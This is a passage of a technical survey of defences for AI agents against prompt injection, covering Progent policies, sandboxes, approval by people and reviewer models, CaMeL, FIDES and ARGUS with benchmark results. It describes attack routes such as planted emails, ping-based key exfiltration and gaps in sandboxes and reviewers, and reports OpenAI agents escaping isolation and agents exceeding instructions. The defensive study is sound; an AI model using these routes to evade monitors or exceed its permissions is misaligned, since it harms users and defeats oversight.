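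When the model calls `send_mail`, such a monitor receives only the tool's name and arguments, not the emails that led to the call. Its decision on a given call therefore doesn't depend on how long the context is or whether one of the emails fooled the model. A limit that exists only in the conversation is less reliable. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those the user has ruled out, for instance by writing "don't push". Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message containing that limit, and advises users who need a guarantee to add a deny rule, which the program applies in every mode.

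The monitor must also be secure against the agent it monitors. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal tests with reduced safeguards, used shared infrastructure to get around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### Fewer tools and narrower credentials

The simplest limit is to leave a tool out, so that the program running the agent doesn't offer it to the model and refuses any call to it. Read-only modes do this for every tool that changes something. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent normally can't edit the user's source code until the user approves its plan. An agent in a read-only mode can still leak data if the mode allows web requests.

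An operator can also have a model filter the tools for each task before the agent reads any outside text. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of filter with their own system for limiting tool calls. With the filter, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks. Removing a whole tool can make the user's task impossible, but keeping it lets an attacker use it with any arguments.

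Credentials add a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's program, because the mail server or code host enforces it. A credential that covers one GitHub project can't open the others, even if the program has a bug. Making credentials expire quickly limits what someone can do with a stolen one, but it helps less against injection, because a fooled agent uses its own credential during the task, while it is still valid.

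The operator can also remove a credential before the agent reads anything. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex gives secrets to a project's setup scripts and deletes them before the agent starts. Issuing credentials for each task would also help against planted text in an agent's memory. In the tests by Das and colleagues, an email from an old session made the assistant leak data when the user later asked about tax. An assistant without permission to send mail while answering that question couldn't have done so.

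### A policy for the inbox assistant

Progent checks the arguments of a call as well as the tool. Its policies are lists of rules, each with this form:

`effect tool when { conditions }, fallback action`

The effect is `allow` or `forbid`. The conditions can compare an argument with a value, look it up in a list, measure its length or match it against a text pattern, and can combine these tests with "and", "or" and "not". The fallback determines what happens when the program blocks a call. It can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message to the model.

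Suppose the user asks the inbox assistant to summarise the new mail and send the summary to priya@example.com, a colleague. The operator has a standing rule against sending mail outside the company. Leaving out the fallbacks, the policy could be:

```
Operator's rule for every task
  forbid send_mail when { not (to match "^[^@]+@example\.com$") }

Rules for this task
  allow read_mail when { only_new == true }
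  allow send_mail when { to == "priya@example.com" }
```

The assistant reads the new mail and follows the injected instructions in the third message. It calls `send_mail` with an outside address in `to` and the password-reset email in `body`. The program looks up the operator's rules for `send_mail` and checks the condition against the actual address. The address doesn't end in @example.com, so the `forbid` rule applies and the mail tool doesn't run. By default, the model receives a message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue with the user's task.

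The assistant then calls `send_mail` with Priya's address and the summary. The operator's rule doesn't apply this time, so the program checks the rules for this task. The second one allows the call, and the program sends the message. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so it would have stopped the assistant from writing to another colleague. Within each list, it checks `forbid` rules before `allow` rules.

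Small mistakes in such a policy can let the assistant send mail to an attacker. If the operator's pattern were just "example.com", it would accept the address drop@example.com.attacker.net. If the mail tool had a `bcc` argument, the assistant could send Priya the summary and copy the attacker, because neither `send_mail` rule restricts that argument. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors when they write them. Progent's developers provide a type checker and a tool that finds overlapping conditions, but a rule can pass both and still allow more than its author meant.

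### Policies that a model writes and updates

Writing new rules by hand for every request is impractical, so Progent has a language model write them. The model bases the first policy only on the user's request and the tool descriptions, so an attacker can't influence that policy as long as the descriptions come from a source the operator trusts.

Some tasks need permissions that nobody can predict from the request. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user tells an agent to do what Alice's weekly to-do email says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the agent needs more tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can narrow again to allow messages only to that name. But one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The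 model that writes the policy also reads this instruction and may propose allowing the forwarding.

Progent deals with this by comparing each proposed policy with the current one. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that P′ would accept and P would not. If there are none, the update only narrows the policy. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the result *monotonic confinement*, because the set of permitted calls can only shrink between one approval and the next.

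The comparison doesn't use a language model, so planted text can't persuade one to accept an expansion. But the comparison also doesn't distinguish good expansions from bad ones. Alice's request for a Slack message and the stranger's request for the inbox both add permissions. Operators can set Progent to approve all expansions, deny them all, decide by tool, or ask a person. If Progent denied them all, the agent in this example could only find Alice's email.

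The operator's standing rules come first, so a task's policy can't permit what they forbid or narrow what they explicitly allow. If the operator permits `read_mail` in general, the rule above that limits it to new messages never takes effect.

### How Progent did on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, the agent gets a user's task, and the data its tools return contain an instruction to do an attacker's task. AgentDojo scores the two tasks separately and also measures how many user tasks the agent completes with no attack. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the attack success rates were:

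| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion denied | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which GPT-4o wrote without seeing any untrusted text. When there was no attack, agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it, although some models completed slightly fewer. Under attack, agents completed more tasks with Progent. They also completed more when the policy could expand than when it was fixed at the start. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so asking a person about them would have caused few interruptions.

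The often-quoted 1.0% comes from the setting that approves every expansion, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. Because no expansion was refused, monotonic confinement gave no protection in that test. The rate stayed low because GPT-4o seldom proposed the permissions an attacker needed. When other models wrote the policies, the rate was higher but still below 5%. The 0% in the last row relies on the opposite assumption, that the user never approves a malicious address.

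*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that text planted in a tool result may lead the model that writes the policy to loosen the rules when it updates them. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, including text that told the model to permit more tools and an automated search for better wording. When every expansion of the policy was approved, the attacks raised the success rate only marginally. Nasr and colleagues broke many defences with stronger searches, so I would rely on this result less than on the comparison of policies, which doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

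AgentDojo also suits this kind of defence because its attackers usually want something the user's task doesn't require, so a policy can forbid it without blocking the user's task. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steer a travel agent towards a different hotel. They argue that someone who controls the hotel information could falsify it without any injection. That is reasonable, but both attacks work through permitted calls, and the researchers don't claim that Progent stops attacks of that kind. They also had to correct the scoring of one Slack attack, because the benchmark counted the attack as successful even when Progent had blocked the harmful call.

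In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the broader criticism that the simplified services in AgentDojo and similar benchmarks leave out the changing state and realistic chains of tool calls in which some attacks develop.

On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9% with little change in the number of tasks completed. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of tools the task needed. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust reduced the rate to zero. Progent also helped models that already resisted most attacks, reducing the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%.

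### Shells and sandboxes

Argument rules work well when an argument has a clear meaning, like the recipient of an email. A coding agent's main tool is often a *shell*, which takes a line of text and runs it as a command. Users can write rules for these commands, usually based on how they begin. But a rule that allows every command beginning with `python` allows almost anything, because a Python program can read files, delete them or send them over the network.

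Many people write rules like this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff, including one person's rule that let Codex start a second copy of itself with no restrictions.

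Even a narrow rule can fail if its author overlooks something a command can do. At one time, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown sites, but it ran `ping`, which tests a network connection, without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a researcher exploited this by hiding an instruction in a code file for the agent to read secret keys and then ping an address that contained them. The computer looked up the address by sending a request that carried the keys to the attacker's server.

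A *sandbox* uses the operating system to limit which files a process can read or change and which sites it can contact. It doesn't need to interpret commands, and its limits also apply to any program that a command starts. A sandbox has to restrict both files and the network, because an agent with unrestricted network access can send out anything it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access may be able to change a settings file or a startup script to give itself network access later. Codex therefore makes the folder with its own settings read-only, even inside a project that the agent may edit.

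Sandboxes have gaps too. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic notes that the agent's file and web tools run outside it, as do local servers that connect other tools, so a sandbox rule that stops shell commands from reading a file doesn't stop the file tool from reading it. Users who want one boundary around everything have to run the entire program in a container or virtual machine.

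A list of permitted sites can also be too broad. In its May 2026 documentation, Anthropic warned that allowing a site as broad as github.com could give attackers a way to steal data, because anyone can have an account there. The sandbox relied on the site name a program gave and didn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program could name a permitted site and reach a different one.

Some ordinary software doesn't work inside a sandbox, including Docker, which developers use to package and run programs. Claude Code may therefore retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the mode, the user approves the retry, a second model reviews it, or it runs without either check. Users can turn these retries off, but some commands will then fail.

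### Approval by people

Asking a person to approve each request may not reliably separate good requests from bad ones, because people approve nearly everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to read plans more closely.

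Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives better evidence, because every tester saw a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. A long session therefore makes user approval a weaker safeguard, even if it has no effect on the model. The testers had less to lose than real users, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these approval requests. Even so, real users would have to refuse dangerous commands several times as often to stop most of them.

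It is hard for a person approving an agent's actions to stay alert when so many requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with figures based on OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The other 720 would interrupt the user, and an automated reviewer rejects only seven of them. A person doing the reviewer's job would have to spot about one bad request in a hundred, usually while thinking about something else.

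Interruptions also lead people to remove the limits. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission requests. A drawback of a restriction is therefore that people may find it annoying enough to turn it off. *Progent*'s figure of 6% suggests that systems could interrupt people less by asking only when the agent needs a new permission. Users might read requests more carefully if they were rare, though nobody has tested this.

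### Approval by a second model

Anthropic and OpenAI now let a model review an agent's actions in place of the user, through auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer in auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. Text planted on a web page therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and a fooled agent's explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. If the agent tries to post secret keys to an outside site, the reviewer can reject the call without knowing what prompted it. A separate detector scans tool results for injections before the agent reads them.

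Auto mode blocked most of the dangerous commands that the paid testers approved. Other tests give an idea of what reviewing models get wrong:

| Test of the reviewer | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, 10,000 actions by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code, 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
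| Claude Code, attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Missed 7% |
| Codex, synthetic injections that run code, steal secrets or upload data | Missed 0.7% |

Anthropic and Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed several of these tests to find failures, so the miss rates don't apply to ordinary use. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering to the injection cases, Codex's reviewer missed 9.8%, mostly because it rated them as not serious enough.

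No attack succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode in a test by Trajectory Labs, but this is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems. With no reviewer, the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, or about once in 1,100 attempts. The test provides more evidence about Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and in 5.83% with Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the test, which left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser tools.

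A reviewing model makes harmful calls less likely, but it doesn't rule them out as a fixed rule does. Trębacz and colleagues found that people and automated attackers could mislead their reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees. A reviewer therefore affects expected harm the way a lower compliance rate does. It reduces how often an attack leads to an action, but not the damage that the permissions allow.

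### Default settings in two coding agents

Most users keep the default settings, so the defaults matter a great deal. Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen different ones. The table describes the defaults for an interactive session on the user's own computer.

| | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits in the project folder | Allowed, except for protected files | Allowed, except for protected files |
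| Shell commands | A second model reviews most of them | Run without approval inside the sandbox |
| Network access for commands | Subject to the same review | Off; the agent has to ask |
| Operating-system sandbox | Off | On |
| Who decides on exceptions | The second model | The user, or a second model if the user chooses |

If Codex follows planted text under these settings, a shell command still can't contact the attacker's server unless someone approves it. In Claude Code, blocking the command depends on the second model flagging it as harmful. Codex therefore has the stronger default against data theft through shell commands, but it interrupts the user more often. A Claude Code user can get similar protection by turning on the sandbox and disabling retries outside it.

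Codex also searches a stored copy of the web by default instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to planted text but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in the sandbox, where it can contact a list of expected sites, is blocked from certain others and needs approval before contacting an unfamiliar one.

When a script runs Claude Code and nobody is there to answer, recent versions normally refuse any tool call that needs approval unless a rule or another program has approved it. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans.

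### Harm through calls the task needs

An attacker can still do damage when a policy permits only what a task requires. Under the policy above, planted text could make the assistant send Priya a false summary, or one that includes the reset link. The program would allow the call because the recipient is correct. Progent doesn't address attacks of this kind, or attacks that change only what the agent tells the user. Shi and colleagues present Progent as one layer of defence, to be used with models that better resist injection.

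Tighter rules can help with some of these cases. A company could limit an agent's payments to accounts it has paid before, with a maximum amount for each. Planted text could then make the agent pay the wrong supplier, but not send money to a stranger. However, a person would have to approve the first payment to every new supplier, and that person may be looking at the altered invoice.

The recipient rule worked in the inbox example because the user had typed Priya's address. If the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to the address Priya gave in her last email, the program would have had to accept an address from an email. The `send_mail` call contains the address but no record of whether it came from Priya's message or the attacker's.

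## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

A program can check where an address came from only if the system keeps the sources separate, and a model that reads all the mail in one context mixes them. Some designs therefore take tools away from an agent once it has read untrusted text. Others have a separate model without tools do the reading. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the principle behind both, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

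### Taking tools away after the first read

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a *fence*, which revokes every tool that planted text could lead the agent to misuse, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted content. In one version, the agent gets the tools back only in a new session. With a fence, the inbox assistant loses `send_mail` as soon as it calls `read_mail`. It can still summarise the mail for the user, but it can't send the summary to Priya.

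Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof assistant to show that an agent with a permanent fence has no leaks beyond those of an imaginary agent that follows the same plan but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Requiring that untrusted text have no influence at all would rule out useful assistants, since an email summary has to depend on the emails. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule set in advance, so it doesn't cover attacks that chain several calls.

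A fence also has to block effects, not just tool names. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) defines an agent's reach as the *closure* of what its tools do, meaning everything the agent can do with them in any combination. One agent in the study started with 43 tools, including a shell. Blocking the tools named for an effect, such as writing files or using the network, left that effect within reach in five of ten categories, because the shell could do the same thing. The count is approximate because the agent itself classified the tools from their descriptions. Similarly, if the inbox assistant loses `send_mail` but can start a second agent that still has it, the assistant can still send mail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same test to data, credentials and services as well as tools, assuming that detection will sometimes fail.

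### Putting less in the context

An agent that has to keep its tools can at least read less untrusted text. If the user asks when Thursday's meeting starts, the program can fetch two messages from the colleague who arranged it instead of the last 200 in the inbox. When the chance of encountering an injection is small, this cuts it about a hundredfold. A relevance filter such as MINE goes further by removing unrelated sentences. Neither method helps much against a malicious email written to match the user's question.

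The program can also delete old tool results, so a poisoned page is in the model's context for one output instead of dozens. But deletion doesn't remove what the model wrote while the page was in its context. If the planted text made the model add "forward the password-reset email" to its plan, that step stays in the plan and looks like the agent's own idea.

### Readers that return one word

A *sub-agent* is a second model that does part of a task in a fresh context. *L3M* (2026) uses one to read bug reports that anyone can write. The sub-agent returns one word from a fixed menu of three, and the program then discards the sub-agent. Text planted in a report can take over the sub-agent, but the sub-agent holds nothing worth misusing. The attacker can change only which word it returns, so each call gives the attacker at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence.

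That limit holds only if neither the timing of the call nor its failure reveals anything more. It also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since an attacker can still turn a "yes" into a "no". The design fails if the main agent opens the page itself.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the version of this idea for many documents *map-reduce*. To collect a month's invoices, the program starts one reader per file, and each reader's output is limited to whether its file is an invoice. A hostile file can be wrongly included, but it can't affect how the readers treat the other files.

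The inbox assistant could handle 200 emails this way, with 200 readers that each return "needs an answer", "needs no answer" or "unsure". The attacker could then get their own email labelled wrongly, but do nothing else. Another thousand emails would add a thousand more labels to the main context, but no text written by strangers. The drawback is that every email needs a separate model call.

A reader model can also return a date or a number. Although these formats keep out sentences, the value itself can be false. For example, the model could return a thief's bank account number, and the agent would then send the money there.

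Free text lets much more through. An accurate summary of the third email includes its request to forward the password-reset message, and the main model then reads that request in a report from its own sub-agent. In the memory tests by Das and colleagues, planted instructions often survived this kind of rewriting, so an operator can't rely on summaries to remove them.

### Willison's dual-model pattern

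Users often want an agent to pass text along, and a menu of three words is no use for that. In April 2023, Willison proposed a design, the *dual LLM pattern*, in which the acting model can move text without reading it. It has three parts:

- The *privileged model* plans the task and calls the tools. It never sees untrusted text.
- The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text. It has no tools.
- The *orchestrator*, an ordinary program, stores the quarantined model's outputs under names such as `$VAR1`.

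To send Priya a summary, the privileged model requests the new mail and receives only the variable name `$VAR1`. It has the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1`, and the result goes into `$VAR2`. It then requests a call to `send_mail` with Priya's address and `$VAR2`, and the orchestrator substitutes the actual text when it makes the call. The third email's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything.

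The attacker can still corrupt the contents of a variable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a drafted reply could contain hidden private data or a new injection aimed at a colleague's assistant. The danger is greater if the recipient's address is also in a variable, because an attacker who changes it can redirect the email.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, deals with corrupted values by recording where each one came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's two models as Willison's pair, except that the privileged model writes a complete program before any tool runs. Ordinary software called an *interpreter* then executes the program line by line.

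Take the request that a rule about recipients couldn't handle: summarise the new mail and send the summary to the address Priya gave in her last email. The privileged model sees this request and the tool descriptions, and nothing else. It might write:

```
mail    = read_mail(only_new=True)
summary = quarantined("Summarise these messages", mail)
last    = read_mail(sender="priya@example.com", limit=1)
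address = quarantined("Find the address Priya gives", last)
send_mail(to=address, body=summary)
```

The interpreter attaches two labels to each value, its sources and its permitted readers. If the operator lets the sender and recipients of each email read it, the labels are:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `mail` | The three senders, including the attacker | The user, the only person on all three messages |
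| `summary` | The same three senders | The user |
| `last` | Priya | Priya and the user |
| `address` | Priya | Priya and the user |

The planted instruction enters `mail` and reaches the quarantined model on the second line. That model may follow the instruction, but it has no tools, and its output becomes the text of `summary`. The program has one `send_mail` call and no step that looks for a password-reset email, and nothing in the mail can add a step.

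Before `send_mail` runs, the interpreter calls a *policy*, a short function that checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. One sensible policy requires the address to come from the user or a colleague. Here it came from Priya's message, so the policy allows the call. If the program had searched all the new mail for an address, the attacker would have been among the sources, and the policy would have refused. A Progent rule could not distinguish the two cases, because the address string would be the same in both.

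A second policy might allow a text to go only to its permitted readers. Priya isn't a permitted reader of `summary`, so this policy blocks what the user asked for. To allow it, the operator has to treat the user's request as permission or have the program ask the user. With either exception, the attacker can still falsify the summary. If the reset email was among the new messages, the attacker can also get its link into the text that goes to Priya.

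CaMeL checks its policies one call at a time, while the program is running. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. Their software turns the program into a finite set of states, then uses a model checker to search every possible path for violations. It can enforce rules about an entire task, such as requiring a security team's agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. It treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

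### Simpler patterns for narrower jobs

CaMeL is an example of one of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. A simpler pattern may be enough for the many agents that do only a few things.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | Change the arguments of those calls |
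| Map-reduce | A separate reader handles each item | Get its own item misjudged |
| Dual LLM | The acting model handles untrusted text only by name | Corrupt the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt values that the policies accept |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

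The last pattern is mainly for hostile text in the user's own message, such as a customer's attempt to talk a sales chatbot into a discount. The second gives less protection than it appears to. If a user asks the assistant to answer an attacker's email, the plan may allow it to search the mailbox and send a reply. Without departing from that plan, text planted in the email could make the assistant search for something confidential and hide it in the reply as invisible characters.

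### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests CaMeL with recent models. Its setup splits AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents, such as one for email and one for the calendar, and adds an agent that takes the user's request and delegates the work. Each figure below is the attack success rate over 949 attacked tasks.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
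|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so the drop comes entirely from keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. The two newest models had little to gain, but the test used the benchmark's own attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that adaptive attacks could succeed more often. CaMeL's main advantage over training is that its separation doesn't depend on how cleverly an attacker words the text.

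Every attack that still worked used free text passed from one agent to another. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had planted a request to email the records to an outside address. The coordinating agent had the records summarised without seeing them, then put the summary into its instructions for a third agent. Although each agent followed CaMeL's rules, the third agent's privileged model treated the instructions, including the planted text, as its user's request and wrote a program that also sent the email.

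Multi-CaMeL, the proposed fix, gives each call between agents two fields. One holds instructions, and the interpreter keeps out anything derived from a tool's output. The other holds values that the receiving agent's privileged model can use only by name.

On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, though by only 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data. If a tool returned records for the wrong date range, for example, the program used them anyway. Developers also had to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model can't see the output.

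Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. Their own agent, which always enforces its rules, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs that included one.

### One label for the whole context

CaMeL tracks values inside a program. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, applies labels to an agent that decides its next step as it goes. Each message has an *integrity* label, trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label, the set of people allowed to read it. A model may use anything in its context, so the context gets the most restrictive combination of the labels on its contents:

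label(context) = label(m₁) ⊔ label(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ)

The symbol ⊔, or *join*, combines the labels of all the messages in the context. For integrity, one untrusted message makes the whole context untrusted. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the people allowed to read every message. If Ana, Ben and Priya may read a report, and Ben, Priya and Tom may read a memo, only Ben and Priya may read text written from both.

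Two policies then restrict tool calls. The agent can make a consequential call only when its context is trusted, and it can send text only to people allowed to read it. Together, these policies would stop the inbox assistant from forwarding the password email, however convincing the attacker's text was.

This rule makes context length matter even when nobody is attacking. Let *u* be the share of items that an outsider could have written. After *n* independent items, the chance that the context is still trusted is

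(1 − *u*)ⁿ

If one in 20 of the files a coding agent reads comes from outside its company, the chance that it has read no outside file is 49% after 14 files and 8% after 50. For an inbox or the open web, *u* is close to 1, so the agent usually loses its permissions on the first item it reads, even though very few web pages contain planted instructions. The label records who could have written the text, not whether anyone attacked, so users face the restrictions on every task. The set of permitted readers also shrinks as the agent reads more, and after a few private emails it may contain only the user.

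Summarising a long context doesn't restore the permissions, because the summary comes from the same text and needs the same label. FIDES avoids most of the loss by isolating items. When a tool returns something that would make the context's label more restrictive, the program puts it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The main context then keeps its label, however many emails the agent fetches. Garby and colleagues offer programmers a similar choice with two commands. The `fork` command runs a step in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discards the copy, and `clear` empties the conversation.

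FIDES can also ask a quarantined model a question about a variable and restrict the form of the answer. Its labels record this form, because a yes or no carries at most one bit. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model reports whether there is a request, and the main model sees only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker could create a false meeting but couldn't get the assistant to do anything else.

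Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, policies cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. GPT-4o often confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Newer models would probably lose less, as they did with CaMeL, but some of the loss remains with any model because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid.

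With the policies on, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent without them. Costa and colleagues judged those three to be harmless or wrongly scored, which leaves no successful attacks. However, they had labelled a data field untrusted only if some attack in the benchmark used it. This required knowing in advance where attacks could come from, which an operator with a real mailbox doesn't know. An operator who fails to label an untrusted field leaves a gap for attacks, but labelling everything as untrusted to avoid this will block more work than the table shows.

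### What the guarantees leave out

The proof for FIDES covers *explicit secrecy*, which means that secret data can't flow directly to a place where an outsider can read it. An outsider may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order, as in the link-by-link attack on Claude's web tool. FIDES could stop that attack only through its other policy, and only if the operator counts opening a link as a consequential action.

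Garby and colleagues found a related gap in CaMeL. When a secret decides whether the program changes a variable, CaMeL's interpreter marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. A program can therefore reveal that an account balance is high by leaving a variable unchanged. The variable keeps its public label, so the program is allowed to send it out. CaMeL's loop for retrying failed programs can also reveal one bit per attempt. An attacker doesn't normally write CaMeL's programs, so exploiting these gaps is harder than planting a sentence in text the model reads, but the gaps rule out a general security proof for CaMeL as it stands.

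Their own system closes both gaps. They proved with the proof checker Lean that, for every program in their language, changing the inputs an observer shouldn't learn about can't change the probabilities of what that observer sees, except by making the program fail to finish. Programmers can still upgrade a value's integrity label with an explicit command. Confidentiality remains protected when they do, but an operator has to decide which upgrades are safe.

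Tracking is most precise when software can follow each value, but models make that difficult. *PACE* (2026) tries to detect when a model has copied untrusted text into a tool call, including text in encodings such as base64. It misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments, and short, ordinary values can match by accident. FIDES avoids these misses by treating everything the model writes as influenced by everything already in its context, but the agent loses permissions as a result.

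All of these designs also assume that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. If a user pastes in text with a hidden instruction, or the operator installs a tool with a malicious description, the privileged model reads that text directly.

An attack can also succeed without departing from the plan. In an AgentDojo task, a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well as the biller. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* notes that a list of approved payees stops this attack, but doesn't stop an attack that makes the agent pay an approved biller twice.

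### When the right action depends on the untrusted text

A user may ask an assistant to do whatever Priya requests in her latest email. A privileged model that can't read the email can't write a program specific to her request. It can include branches for likely requests, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a file, and have the quarantined model select one. A request that no branch covers then fails, and an attacker who can influence the selection can pick any branch.

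*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 40 such tasks, with eight kinds of attack on each. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The attacker has added a note to the bill that tells the agent to send the same amount to another account as a service charge. A filter that allows only the tools the task needs must allow payments, so it also allows the second payment.

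Their defence, ARGUS, lets the agent read the bill but checks the evidence for each action. It keeps a graph of which texts led to which actions and works in four steps:

1. When new text arrives, a model divides it into passages and marks each as benign or anomalous. A claim that nothing earlier in the task supports counts as anomalous.
2. Before the agent changes anything, a model traces each argument of the call back to the passages that support it.
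3. If any of those passages is anomalous, a model checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same argument.
4. A final check compares the action with limits taken from the user's request.

The amount and account on the electricity bill pass these checks. The service charge fails because nothing else in the task supports it, and ARGUS returns a hint so that the agent can try again. With GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

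| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without attack | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 1.00× |
| Tool filter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 0.81× |
| ACE, which plans from the request alone | 11.6% | 80.0% | 1.26× |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 1.27× |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 1.24× |

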